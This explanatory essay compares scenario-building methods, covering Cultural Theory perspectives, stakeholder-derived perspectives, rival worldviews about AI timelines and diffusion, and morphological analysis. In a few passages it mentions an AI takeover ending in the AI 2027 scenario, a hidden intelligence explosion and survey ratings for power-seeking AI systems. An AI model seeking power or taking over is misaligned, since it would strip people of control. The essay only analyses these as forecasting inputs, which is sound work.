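The hierarchist utopia had the highest carbon dioxide concentration of the three, although one might expect it to fall in the middle. Van Asselt and colleagues explain that hierarchists expect less from energy-efficient technology and markets than individualists do, and do not expect the lifestyle changes that egalitarians do. A forecaster who used the hierarchist run as a central estimate would therefore have chosen the highest of the three.

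The mismatched runs are more useful for testing a policy, because they show what happens if the worldview behind it is wrong. Dutch river managers have often followed the hierarchist style and looked for solutions that benefit everyone. Perspective-based scenarios for the Rhine and Meuse showed that this approach could leave everyone worse off if the climate changes more than hierarchists expect.

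The population case best illustrates the fifth step, comparing the outcomes. The TARGETS team called a future low-risk if world population stayed below 7.7 billion and life expectancy was above 77 years, and high-risk if population was above 12 billion or life expectancy was below 66 years. No management style led to a safe future under every worldview. Van Asselt and colleagues also concluded that a future with an excessive population in miserable health was not credible, because none of the nine runs produced one.

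This last conclusion is too strong. Nine runs can show that a disaster doesn't follow from three sets of beliefs, but a fourth set might lead to it. The result would be more convincing if the builders had looked for assumptions that produce the disaster and then shown that nobody could reasonably hold them.

### Why not change one input at a time?

Modellers more often use sensitivity analysis, which in its simplest form changes one input while holding the others at their central values. An invented example, simpler than TARGETS, shows what this misses. In it, warming equals the effect of one doubling of carbon dioxide multiplied by the number of doublings. The effect of a doubling has a central value of 2 °C and could be from 1 to 4 °C. The number of doublings has a central value of one and could be from 0.5 to 1.5. The central forecast is therefore 2 °C, and changing one input at a time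 gives forecasts between 1 and 4 °C. Changing both together gives forecasts between 0.5 and 6 °C.

Now suppose that people who believe in a sensitive climate also cut emissions hard, while people who believe in an insensitive one do not.

| | Strict policy, 0.5 doublings | Loose policy, 1.5 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive climate, 4 °C per doubling | 2 °C | 6 °C |
| Insensitive climate, 1 °C per doubling | 0.5 °C | 1.5 °C |

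The two utopias, at 2 °C and 1.5 °C, are only half a degree apart, so the two groups' headline forecasts nearly agree. But if the second group sets policy and the first is right about the climate, the world warms by 6 °C, well outside the range from the one-at-a-time analysis.

Varying both inputs at random would also produce the 6 °C case, but only as one draw among many, with nothing to show that it results from a particular group being wrong. Rotmans and van Asselt add that probability-based methods deal with uncertain quantities but ignore uncertainty about the model's structure. A model route can use different equations as well as different numbers. Rotmans and van Asselt still recommend using the other methods alongside perspectives.

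### Can equal treatment ignore evidence?

The grid gives each of its three worldviews the same space, so a reader may think they are equally likely. A worldview would fill a third of the grid even if the evidence contradicted it. The number of runs in which something happens doesn't indicate its probability, because the builders chose how many perspectives to include.

Van Asselt and colleagues reply that pluralism need not mean tolerating every point of view. In their method, perspectives differ only where existing knowledge allows more than one view, and scientists check that each route is consistent. The TARGETS team also calibrated its routes, which normally means adjusting a model until it reproduces past data. This gives some protection, but routes that fit the past equally well can still diverge later, as happened with the two curves titotal fitted to METR's measurements. At the end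 of an assessment, analysts can also score the theory, data and peer acceptance behind its conclusions from 0 to 4, with experimental data scoring 4 and educated guesses 1.

The strength of this reply depends on the kind of uncertainty. Rotmans and van Asselt distinguish uncertainty about climate feedbacks, which research might reduce, from uncertainty about how many children people will choose to have, which may never go away. Equal treatment is easier to defend for fertility than for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which is a physical fact. Once measurements rule out an answer, the route that assumes it should be dropped. The scoring comes too late for this, because the perspectives have already shaped the runs. A better rule would be to review the routes whenever important evidence arrives, and to keep a discredited one only as a labelled test of what happens if planners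 believe it.

### Perspectives that change over time

In the basic grid, a perspective stays the same for the whole period, although real planners change their minds, sometimes after a flood. A pilot project on the River Meuse in the Dutch province of Limburg looked at how the dominant perspective on river management had changed and how it might change again. Fifteen experts from government, shipping, drinking-water supply, nature organisations and research took part in four workshops over a year.

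The project team listed the important beliefs about the river and wrote down a hierarchist, an egalitarian and an individualist position on each. On flood safety, a hierarchist wants to prevent floods, an egalitarian wants people to leave flood-prone land, and an individualist wants buildings there that can withstand a flood. A society's perspective could then be any mixture of positions, which partly addresses the complaint about caricatures.

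On this map, river management was mainly hierarchist and individualist from 1800 to 1960, a period of canal building and economic development. It became more egalitarian between 1960 and 1990, as ecology and water quality gained priority, and then moved back towards hierarchist values as people became more aware of floods.

The team hypothesized that people leave a perspective after enough surprises, meaning events that contradict it. The history fitted this fairly well. Single events did not seem to change the dominant perspective on their own, though they could speed up a change already under way. Many of the causes came from outside river management, such as an industrial accident upstream.

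According to the hypothesis, repeated drought should weaken both the hierarchist and individualist perspectives. But participants in the workshops on the future thought that people might respond by demanding strong government action, or by taking as much water as they could for themselves. Drought could therefore strengthen either perspective, depending on the circumstances.

This is weak evidence about how a society's views change, because most participants held similar views and what they said in the discussion groups did not match their answers to an earlier questionnaire. The project also did not work out how a new policy would alter the river and so influence people's views. But it does show that a scenario can include a change of policy halfway through, which the basic grid leaves out.

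### Perspectives taken from stakeholders

Another limitation of TARGETS was that scientists chose the perspectives and built the routes into the model. Rotmans and van Asselt report that other modellers, policymakers and the public found the results hard to interpret, and conclude that the people concerned should take part. *Incorporating Stakeholder Perspectives into Model-Based Scenarios* (Eker, Van Daalen and Thissen, 2017) went some way towards this by replacing the types of Cultural Theory with six perspectives held by stakeholders in the Dutch gas sector.

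Colleagues had already identified these perspectives with Q-methodology, which statistically groups people who rate a set of statements similarly. Eker and colleagues matched the statements to variables in an existing model of the gas sector. The researchers who had worked with the stakeholders then decided whether each variable should be high or low in each perspective. A "high" input was limited to the top quarter of its range. One perspective, for example, included heavy investment in finding new gas fields, so that input's range shrank from 0.15–0.35 to 0.30–0.35.

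The team ran the model 10,000 times for each perspective and kept the runs whose outputs also fitted that perspective. A "high" output had to end above the median of the runs.

| Perspective | Runs that fitted, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Natural gas remains an important energy source | 28 |
| Renewables prevail | 341 |
| The gas sector adapts to changing conditions | 69 |
| Austerity favours gas as a cheap source | 63 |
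| The country needs all energy sources | 92 |
| Entrepreneurs drive innovation and cut costs | 70 |

These counts look tiny, but they do not by themselves show that the perspectives are incoherent. Each output condition removes half the runs, so eight unrelated conditions would leave only about 39 of 10,000. To find real conflicts, Eker and colleagues compared the outputs in pairs. If $N_i$ runs meet condition $i$ and $N_{ij}$ meet both $i$ and $j$, their measure of incompatibility is

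$$C_{ij}=\frac{N_i-N_{ij}}{N_i}$$

Two unrelated conditions would score about 50%, and the team examined pairs that scored higher. People who trusted in renewables expected both a small share of natural gas in electricity generation and a large share of renewable gas in total gas use. In the model, these conflict because using less natural gas to generate electricity raises electricity prices, which draws biomass into power stations and leaves less for making renewable gas.

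That could mean that the stakeholders had overlooked a connection, that the model was wrong, or that the researchers had mistranslated what people said. The stakeholders may, for instance, have assumed subsidies that the model left out. Eker and colleagues had no opportunity to go back and ask them. Checking pairs for conflict is also central to morphological analysis, which does so before any model is run.

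A drawback of using real perspectives was that they merged worldview with management style. Some of the statements were about what will happen and others about what should happen, but the team treated them all as expectations. As a result, the six perspectives cannot fill a grid of utopias and dystopias. A future study could distinguish worldview from management style by asking people separately what they expect and what they would do.

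The renewable energy results are directly relevant to headline forecasts. The six perspectives differed sharply about renewables, but their ranges for the share of renewables in 2062 overlapped considerably. This overlap is weaker evidence of a shared vision than Eker and colleagues suggest, because a run that assumes trust in gas and one that assumes trust in renewables can end with the same share while differing in how much gas the country uses and where that gas comes from.

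## The main worldviews about AI and the inputs each implies

Scenario builders can find several worldviews about AI in published arguments, whereas the Dutch gas study used questionnaires to identify worldviews. Sarma and colleagues sort the AI worldviews into three archetypes. Scaling maximalists expect today's methods to produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, mostly through more compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, is a well-known example.

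Paradigm-shift advocates think deep learning, the method of training large neural networks used in today's AI, also needs new ideas. The researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they have no model of the world and cannot plan. Advocates who think modest innovations would be enough expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s. Those who think a more radical departure is needed expect it in the 2050s or later.

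Economic skeptics doubt that more capable AI will quickly change the economy. They point to regulation, political opposition and the cost of reorganising firms, and expect AI to transform the economy in the 2040s or later, even if AGI arrives soon.

Sarma and colleagues trace these positions to three cruxes. The capability crux is whether scaling up existing designs is enough for AGI. Training runs costing $10 billion or more should help settle it, since maximalists expect the resulting models to handle unfamiliar problems and long chains of reasoning. The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would transform the economy. It may remain unresolved until AGI exists, because weak economic effects today are consistent with both a technology that spreads slowly and the early years of one that spreads quickly.

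A key disagreement is over takeoff speed, or how quickly AI improves once it reaches human level. Some people expect years of gradual, visible progress. Others expect AI that does AI research to compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside a laboratory where outsiders cannot see it. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold AI back for a decade or more.

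Maximalists expect AGI earliest and the most doubtful paradigm-shift advocates expect it latest, but economic skeptics could expect it at any point in that range, so their view is not a midpoint between the other two. A planner who averaged a maximalist's 2030 with a paradigm-shift advocate's 2050 would prepare for AGI in 2040. That plan would not help if AGI arrived in 2030 and the economy took 20 years to absorb it.

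Economic skeptics also respond to different evidence. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest surged in the work of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI's effects to be slow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called this reaction strange. Their forecast did not assume that capabilities would stall, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change how many people support it.

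### Two causal chains

The most detailed maximalist account is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In this scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres and uses them to train a model with 200 times the compute of GPT-4. Its AI agents are unreliable at everyday errands but increasingly useful to programmers. As the AI Futures Project's *Our first project* summarises it, AI fully automates coding in early 2027, and by the end of that year AI systems doing AI research have set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of capability gains. The scenario has two endings, one an AI takeover and the other roughly a utopia.

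The bottleneck in this chain is AI research. Once AI can do that research, progress speeds up and the remaining obstacles fall quickly.

The AI 2027 team wrote their scenario one period at a time, then threw it away and wrote it again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy, which makes the scenario closer to a forecast than most. But 2027 was only their most likely year, and their medians were later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written, so the scenario as a whole does not represent its writers' median view.

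Narayanan and Kapoor published their rival account, *AI as Normal Technology*, two weeks later with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Their chain starts with the invention of new AI methods. Companies then turn the methods into products, people adopt the products, and organisations eventually change how they work. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example from software. Language models led to AI code editors, which let individuals make simple apps, and this could in time lead to extremely personalised software.

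Each step has its own speed limit. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which took decades of experimentation. The bottleneck is therefore outside the laboratory, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI cannot remove it.

They apply the same reasoning to the making of AI products. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also had to improve through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how fast developers could expand each round of driving. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how such delays can arise because developers must wait for real-world data and because people may not want to be test subjects.

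The main counterargument, which *Lab vs. Life* mentions, is that an AI trained to be a superhuman coder might pick up general skills, such as planning, and then need little feedback in other fields. If so, the two decades that cars took would be a poor guide. Even the economic skeptics' case therefore rests partly on a technical assumption about AI capability, namely how far skills transfer.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that 2027 will look much like 2025, but decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview. Scenario builders who want to model their view must therefore choose the numbers themselves.

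### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published that November, lists 11 points of agreement. Six are about how AI will develop or behave, and for each one the two sides hold different beliefs about what comes later. In the article, "strong AGI" means AI that does virtually everything at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply.

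| Both sides accept | *AI 2027* side | "Normal technology" side |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology before strong AGI | This period ends around the time AI automates AI research | It lasts as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan |
| Strong AGI within ten years would not be normal | It will probably arrive in that time | It needs feedback from the real world, which limits the pace |
| AI could match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Some benchmarks are important evidence about automating AI research | Humans will still be better at many jobs for at least 50 years |
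| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Developers will probably fix this within ten years | It will probably take much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Far more powerful AI will follow very soon | It will spread as earlier technologies did |
| Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI act on human values | A solution is essential, because other controls will fail on superhuman AI | Other controls will help to manage AI |

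The other five points concern policy. Both sides want to keep current AI from controlling critical systems autonomously. They also want transparency and independent audits, governments that understand the industry, and wider use of AI. Both agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, although only one side expects an explosion at all.

They even agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side only barely agreed. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Thomas Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. A survey limited to the next three years would have grouped all five people together.

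Events in 2026 have already overtaken one of the article's shared expectations, that AI would not be able to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. By May, Kapoor and Narayanan were describing mounting evidence in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that teams of agents could do this on certain tasks. The post, written with three colleagues, criticised Google for not releasing the code or logs behind its claim that agents had built an operating system for $916.

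The forecast about benchmarks fits the recent record. Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems often reach near-top scores on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. The expectation about booking flights is harder to check because it concerned rare but spectacular failures and covered the period to the end of 2029.

Both sides expected AI to take longer to work autonomously than it did, so their agreement did not make the forecast reliable. The error weakens the idea that AI will remain mostly a tool more than it weakens the argument that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the hard limits to arise where new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, as in drug testing, and agents that work alone for longer do not remove those limits.

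### Turning the archetypes into inputs

To run a model under each worldview, a builder has to turn the descriptions into numbers. The values in the table below are only illustrative. They follow the general direction of Sarma and colleagues' descriptions, but no forecaster supplied them. The table covers five years and includes the compute used to serve customers, but not the compute used for training.

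| Illustrative input | Scaling maximalist | Paradigm-shift advocate | Economic skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | 2.3-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year | 1.2-fold a year |
| Efficiency growth (AI work per unit of compute) | 4-fold a year | 2-fold a year | 4-fold a year |
| Response of demand to price (extra use when the price falls 1%) | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Speed of adoption (share of suitable work using AI after five years, from 6% now) | 90% | 45% | 30% |
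| Feedback from AI research (speed-up from AI in year five) | 5-fold | 1.2-fold | 5-fold |

This economic skeptic agrees with the maximalist about efficiency and research feedback, and disagrees only about customers. The efficiency figures already include the effect of research feedback.

The rows have to fit together. Let $E$ be the growth in efficiency over five years, $A$ the growth in adoption and $\varepsilon$ the response of demand to price. If the price of AI work falls $E$-fold, each adopter uses $E^{\varepsilon}$ times as much. Each unit of work now needs only $1/E$ as much compute, so the compute that customers need grows by

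$$C=A\,E^{\varepsilon-1}$$

For the maximalist, $E=4^5=1{,}024$ and $A=90/6=15$, so $C$ is 60, which is growth of about 2.3-fold a year. For the skeptic, $A$ is 5 and $C$ is 2.5. A skeptic who assumed the maximalist's compute growth would have to explain who would use the additional compute.

Forecasters cannot even agree on the present value of some inputs. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates how much AI speeds up coding at AGI companies. Kokotajlo's median was 2-fold. A survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4-fold, while a METR study found 1.04- to 1.2-fold, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In the update's simple model, the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and the automated coder arrives when the speed-up reaches 20-fold. If it is $u$ today, the wait in months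 is

$$5\log_2\!\left(\frac{20-1}{u-1}\right)$$

That gives 13 months from the Anthropic figure, 21 from Kokotajlo's and 44 from METR's lowest. The dispute about today's speed-up therefore moves the date by more than two and a half years, even with the same assumptions about the future.

### A power plan in the wrong world

The perspective-based method tests a policy against a world that behaves as someone else expects. Suppose a country's data centres use 2 gigawatts (GW) of electricity to serve AI customers, and the energy needed per unit of compute will fall 2.5-fold in five years. With the inputs above, demand would then be 48 GW in the maximalist's world, 6 GW in the paradigm-shift advocate's and 2 GW in the skeptic's.

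| Electricity available for AI | Maximalist's world | Skeptic's world |
|---|---|---|
| 48 GW | Enough | 46 GW unused |
| 2 GW | 46 GW short | Enough |

Suppose the government shares the maximalist's view and starts building 46 GW of new supply, but the skeptic turns out to be right. For the first few years, the plan looks good because AI improves exactly as fast as the government expected. The two worldviews have the same efficiency growth and research feedback, so officials who follow benchmark scores would have no reason to stop building.

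The error shows up in revenue. If prices fall in line with efficiency, customers' spending grows by the same factor as the compute they need, so AI companies that borrowed expecting 60-fold revenue growth get 2.5-fold and cancel orders for chips and electricity. Electric cars, heating or further AI training might absorb some of the surplus, but taxpayers or other electricity customers could have to pay for the rest. Investors who kept funding training at a loss would hide the surplus for longer and probably make it bigger.

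The opposite mistake is also expensive. If a skeptical government adds no supply and the maximalist is right, customers can get only one twenty-fourth of the compute they want, and companies build elsewhere. A cautious planner could secure sites, permits and grid connections early, then order power stations in stages as adoption and revenue grow. This costs more than guessing correctly, and it works only if the stations can be finished before the demand arrives.

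The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a normative scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. If AI is a normal technology, superintelligence would not arrive in 2030 anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic intervention would then make things much worse.

They prefer resilience, which means spreading defences throughout society, and warn in their newsletter that efforts to stop dangerous AI from spreading depend on a single chokepoint. But in the world of *AI 2027*, society might have only months to build those defences. The policies in the joint article, such as audits and government expertise, look useful in both worlds, though they may not be enough in the more dangerous one.

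### Do real experts fit the archetypes?

Sarma and colleagues call their archetypes ideal types and expect individuals to hold hybrid views. They based the archetypes on published work, not a survey of experts, so nobody knows how many people fit each one.

The journalist Derek Thompson holds a clearly hybrid view. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its risks justify extraordinary government action. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on AI that improves itself, argues that models may progress quickly but deployment will be slow. *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is improving itself but argues that this won't lead to a fast takeoff.

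Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who mix the two worldviews risk an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". But in the same guide they accept that someone could agree with them about the economy and not about safety, because the two arguments barely overlap. Thompson's combination is therefore coherent, since a firm has to reorganise before AI makes it more productive, but a criminal can misuse a new model without doing so. The warning applies better to beliefs that depend on each other, such as the skeptic's forecast of slow adoption and the maximalist's forecast of compute growth.

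People also change their minds. Between April and November 2025, *AI 2027*'s main forecasters moved their medians two to four years later, and Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their dates for the automated coder earlier again. One reader of the early 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues placed himself between the two men, then found on checking his numbers that he was close to Lifland on two milestones, and admitted that his views were not very stable.

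These changes were mostly to dates, though, not to the causal chain behind them. Kokotajlo still expects automated AI research to drive the rest. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan still expects the transformation to take decades. This is some reason to build scenarios from worldviews rather than dates. But people who have publicly defended a worldview may be unusually slow to give it up, so other experts could be less consistent.

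Hybrid views are a bigger problem for the archetypes than for the cruxes. Sarma and colleagues describe two positions on capability, two on diffusion and three on takeoff, which makes 12 possible combinations. Their summary of the archetypes has only four rows, even after splitting the paradigm-shift advocates in two. Some of the missing combinations may be contradictory, but people hold others, such as fast progress in the laboratory with slow diffusion outside it. A scenario builder who starts from the 12 combinations and removes only the contradictory ones would keep these hybrid views.

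## Morphological analysis: combining assumptions and removing contradictions

Morphological analysis lists every combination of assumptions and discards those whose assumptions contradict each other. Twelve combinations of positions on AI can be read in a few minutes, but adding compute, demand and deployment raises the number to hundreds or thousands.

The Swiss-American astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed it at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. Álvarez and Ritchey (2015), in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, draw on some 80 published articles that use it, on subjects from engineering design to policy. Zwicky himself used it on rocket propulsion, and *Morphological Analysis of Technologies using Multidimensional Scaling* notes that Robert Ayres described its use in technological forecasting in 1969. Tom Ritchey of the Swedish Morphological Society,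 who works with a computerised version, calls it general morphological analysis. It has six steps:

1. State the question and choose the factors that matter most to it.
2. List the possible states of each factor, so that they cover every case and do not overlap. The resulting table is the morphological field.
3. Form every configuration, taking one state from each factor.
4. Take each pair of states from different factors and judge whether the two can exist together. This is the cross-consistency assessment.
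5. Discard every configuration that contains a rejected pair.
6. Select a few contrasting survivors and write them up as scenarios.

In practice, people go back and forth between the steps. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, calls the fourth step a "garbage detector", because the first attempt usually shows that some states are too vague to judge.

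The method is practical because pairs are much less numerous than configurations. If there are $k$ factors and factor $i$ has $n_i$ states, the number of configurations $T$ and the number of pair judgements $J$ are

$$T=n_1\times n_2\times\dots\times n_k,\qquad J=\sum_{i<j}n_i n_j$$

Nine factors with four states each give 262,144 configurations but require only 576 pair judgements. A tenth would raise the total to more than a million configurations but add only 144 judgements.

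### A field with 162 configurations

An invented field for AI in 2035 shows how this works. It has four factors with three states and one with two.

| Factor | States |
|---|---|
| Growth in compute | Fast, slow, none |
| Best AI | AGI, expert in some jobs, assistant only |
| Customers' spending on AI | Large, moderate, small |
| Firms reorganised around the best AI | Most, some, few |
| AI research | Mostly by AI, mostly by people |

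An "assistant" cannot do any job without human supervision, while research "by AI" is done without it. A real morphological field would also need numbers to define words like "fast" and "large".

Four factors with three states each and one with two give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162 configurations. Checking them for contradictions takes 78 pairwise judgements. The six pairs of three-state factors need nine judgements each, for a total of 54, and the four pairs that include the two-state factor need six each, for a total of 24.

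We first reject "assistant only" together with research "mostly by AI". The other three factors can still take any state, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 configurations contain this pair, and removing them leaves 135. Next, we reject fast growth in compute together with small spending, because somebody has to pay for the chips. That pair occurs in 18 configurations, but the first rejection already removed three of them, so the second removes 15 and leaves 120.

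Later rejections tend to remove fewer combinations because they overlap with earlier ones, but rejecting a small share of pairs can still remove most of the field. Kempf's bachelor's thesis, *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling* (2015), uses a field of 16,200 possible holidays. Rejecting 43 of its 397 pairs, about 11%, removed 71% of the holidays.

### Logic, evidence and values

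Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for rejecting a pair. One is logical contradiction, which follows from the meaning of the words. For example, a Swedish project on bomb shelters could not combine building them only in the largest cities with giving everyone in the country shelter of the same quality.

An empirical rejection depends on what we know about the world. In a Japanese project on disasters, the assessors rejected pairing earthquakes with a strategy of preventing the hazard, because nobody can yet stop an earthquake. New technology could reverse such a judgement.

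People can also reject a pair because it conflicts with their values or their idea of good practice. Swedish fire chiefs thought that giving specialised equipment to rescue services with little training was possible but bad policy.

In the AI field, combining "assistant only" with research by AI is a logical contradiction, so everyone who accepts the definitions should reject it. Rejecting the combination of fast compute growth and small spending is an empirical judgment, and someone could object that investors or governments, rather than customers, might pay for the chips.

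Rejecting a combination because of values would be a mistake here. Suppose an assessor rejects the combination of AGI and research done mostly by AI, believing that people ought to stay in charge of such research. That belief is a reason to try to prevent this future, but it could happen anyway, and removing it from the analysis would leave planners unprepared for the outcome they most wanted to avoid. Values can properly be used in a field of policy options, though Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, advises assessors to use them with care and label them clearly.

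Ritchey normally has assessors choose from three grades, which are possible, possible but doubtful, and impossible. He recommends writing down the reason for each judgement straight away, because people soon forget it and clients will ask for it.

### Two assessors and one matrix

A scaling maximalist and an economic skeptic might both accept the two rejections already made in the AI field, and then each reject two more pairs.

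| Pair | Scaling maximalist | Economic skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, few firms reorganised | Rejects: firms that use AGI would drive out the rest | Keeps |
| AGI, research mostly by people | Rejects: AI companies would put AGI to work on research at once | Keeps: law or caution could prevent this |
| AGI, most firms reorganised | Keeps | Rejects: reorganising takes too long |
| Fast growth in compute, few firms reorganised | Keeps: AI companies can use the chips for research | Rejects: there would be too few customers |

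The maximalist is left with 88 configurations and the skeptic with 94. They share 74, but only eight of those include AGI, out of the maximalist's 16 with AGI and the skeptic's 28. If both people gave AGI by 2035 a 50% chance, their headline forecasts would match even though they expected it to arrive in largely different worlds.

The skeptic's list of AGI futures is longer only because the skeptic has ruled out fewer combinations. It doesn't mean the skeptic thinks AGI is more likely.

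A completed matrix can therefore record a disagreement precisely if it shows who rejected what. If the two had to agree on a single matrix, they might reject everything that either doubted and publish the 74. Readers would then see neither the future in which AGI transforms most firms nor the one in which few firms use it.

The two assessors can also use the matrix to argue about specific pairs. Ritchey warns assessors to reject a pair only if the two states conflict directly. The skeptic rejects fast compute growth with few reorganised firms because few customers would bring in little money. But spending is a separate factor, and both assessors have already rejected fast growth with small spending. The skeptic's extra rejection also removes futures in which a few firms, or many private users, spend a great deal. If the skeptic accepts this point and withdraws the rejection, the skeptic's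 list grows from 94 to 104 futures. The assessors would still disagree about how quickly firms can reorganise around AGI.

### Ten scenarios for the next thousand years

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) applies the whole procedure to Earth's distant future, to help astronomers decide what signs of technology to look for on other planets. Astronomers have often assumed that a civilisation's energy use keeps growing. In 1964 Nikolai Kardashev calculated that, at 1% growth a year, it would take 3,200 years for humanity to use as much power as the Sun produces. The researchers instead looked for a range of consistent futures for human technology a thousand years from now.

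Their first field described society. The economy could have scarcity or not, political power could belong to one, a few, all or none, and society could be hierarchical or distributed. That makes 16 configurations and 20 pairs. The team scored each pair from 0 to 3 for consistency and rejected the eight that scored below 2. Three configurations survived:

- scarcity, rule by one and a hierarchical society
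- scarcity, rule by a few and a hierarchical society, which is closest to the present
- no scarcity, rule by all and a distributed society

Anthropic's language model Claude made a first assessment of whether each pair was consistent, with short arguments for and against. The researchers reviewed these, corrected some mistakes and made the final decisions. They say this saved a lot of time. Human review is only a partial safeguard, though, because a fluent argument can sway the person checking it.

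The second field described technology. Its five factors, which included how technology relates to the biosphere and where in space most of it is, gave 360 configurations and 113 pairs. This time the team kept only pairs with the top score, rejecting 50 pairs and leaving 11 configurations. Combining these with the three societies gave 33 possibilities. The team judged 16 of them compatible and merged similar ones into ten scenarios.

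Growth continues in four of the ten scenarios, and in only one is it fast enough to lead to interstellar expansion. This usefully challenges the habit of extending a single trend.

The strictness of the second check is harder to defend. A pair with a score of 2 was consistent enough for the first field but not for the second. The higher standard made the list shorter and easier to work with, but a long list does not make the futures on it less coherent. According to Ritchey, most fields keep between 1% and 10% of their configurations, but fields about the distant future often keep many more because it is hard to rule things out so far ahead. The technology field kept only 3%, despite its thousand-year horizon.

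### A survey in place of pair judgements

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies morphological analysis to advanced AI, using 14 factors that include the timeline, the speed of takeoff, the type of race between countries or companies, technical safety and international governance. Each factor has three or four states. The paper reports 47 states in total but lists 46, which form 15,116,544 configurations.

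Usually a small group of experts discusses the pairs. Because experts disagree so much about AI, Kilian and colleagues instead sent out a survey to AI companies, universities, risk analysts and online forums. Respondents rated each state by itself, for how likely it was and how much it would affect society and security. The team received 79 sets of likelihood ratings and 42 sets of impact ratings. Some of the average ratings, out of 100, were:

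| State | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, within minutes to days | 45 | 88 |
| AI arms race between countries | 67 | 86 |
| AI systems that seek power and resources | 65 | 84 |
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 42 | 78 |
| Advanced AI in 20 to 40 years | 66 | 59 |
| Advanced AI in over 40 years | 43 | 34 |

The respondents considered a fast takeoff the most serious possibility but not an especially likely one. They thought companies in several countries were more likely to develop advanced AI (66) than a single laboratory or government programme (38). These ratings date from 2022, and most forecasts of AGI have moved much earlier since then. The likelihood ratings are also not probabilities. The ratings for the three timelines add up to 151, whereas probabilities could not total more than 100% because the timelines exclude each other.

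To form scenarios, Kilian and colleagues averaged the ratings of the two states in each pair. They then used k-means, an algorithm that groups items with similar numbers, to sort the pairs into four clusters, and built a scenario from each:

- *Balancing Act*: countries turn inward, AI improves slowly, and advanced AI arrives after about 2062.
- *Accelerating Change*: powerful companies in the West develop advanced AI between about 2042 and 2062, faster than institutions can adapt.
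- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: in the same period, general intelligence emerges from many limited AI systems that communicate with each other.
- *Emergence*: an arms race leads to a fast takeoff outside the West before 2042. This was the least likely scenario and the one with the greatest impact.

An average of two likelihood ratings cannot show whether the two states are compatible. For example, in one state AI systems are widely available through open-source networks (likelihood 49), while in the arms race governments start to control access to them (67). An assessor might well reject that pair, yet its average is 58, higher than the 53 for AGI with a competitive but gradual takeoff, which is a coherent pair.

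Kilian and colleagues did include a step to remove inconsistent pairs, but it probably removed little except pairs of states from the same factor, such as a slow and a fast takeoff. They report 1,120 pairs after this step, although the 14 factors have only 981 pairs of states from different factors. The survey materials also define three kinds of superintelligence, and counting these as a fifteenth factor brings the total to 1,119, one fewer than reported.

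The averages also discard each respondent's combination of beliefs, just as a median date does. The study usefully lists factors and what people thought about each one separately in 2022, but it provides much less evidence that its four scenarios are internally consistent. Kilian and colleagues themselves note that *Accelerating Change* has good safety standards and governance despite its geopolitical rivalry.

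None of its 14 factors covers customers' demand, electricity or how quickly firms reorganise. The factor called "diffusion" refers to who possesses advanced AI, not how widely people use it. An economic skeptic could fill in the whole survey without being able to express their main disagreement with a maximalist. Checking the pairs can't add a factor that the builders left out, so people with different worldviews should help choose the factors before anyone judges pairs.

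### Contradictions among three states

Even a careful check of every pair can miss a contradiction among three options. In Kempf's holiday field, the options include a trip of one to two weeks, an all-inclusive hotel and a cost between €250 and €500. Any two of these are possible together, but no trip can combine all three.

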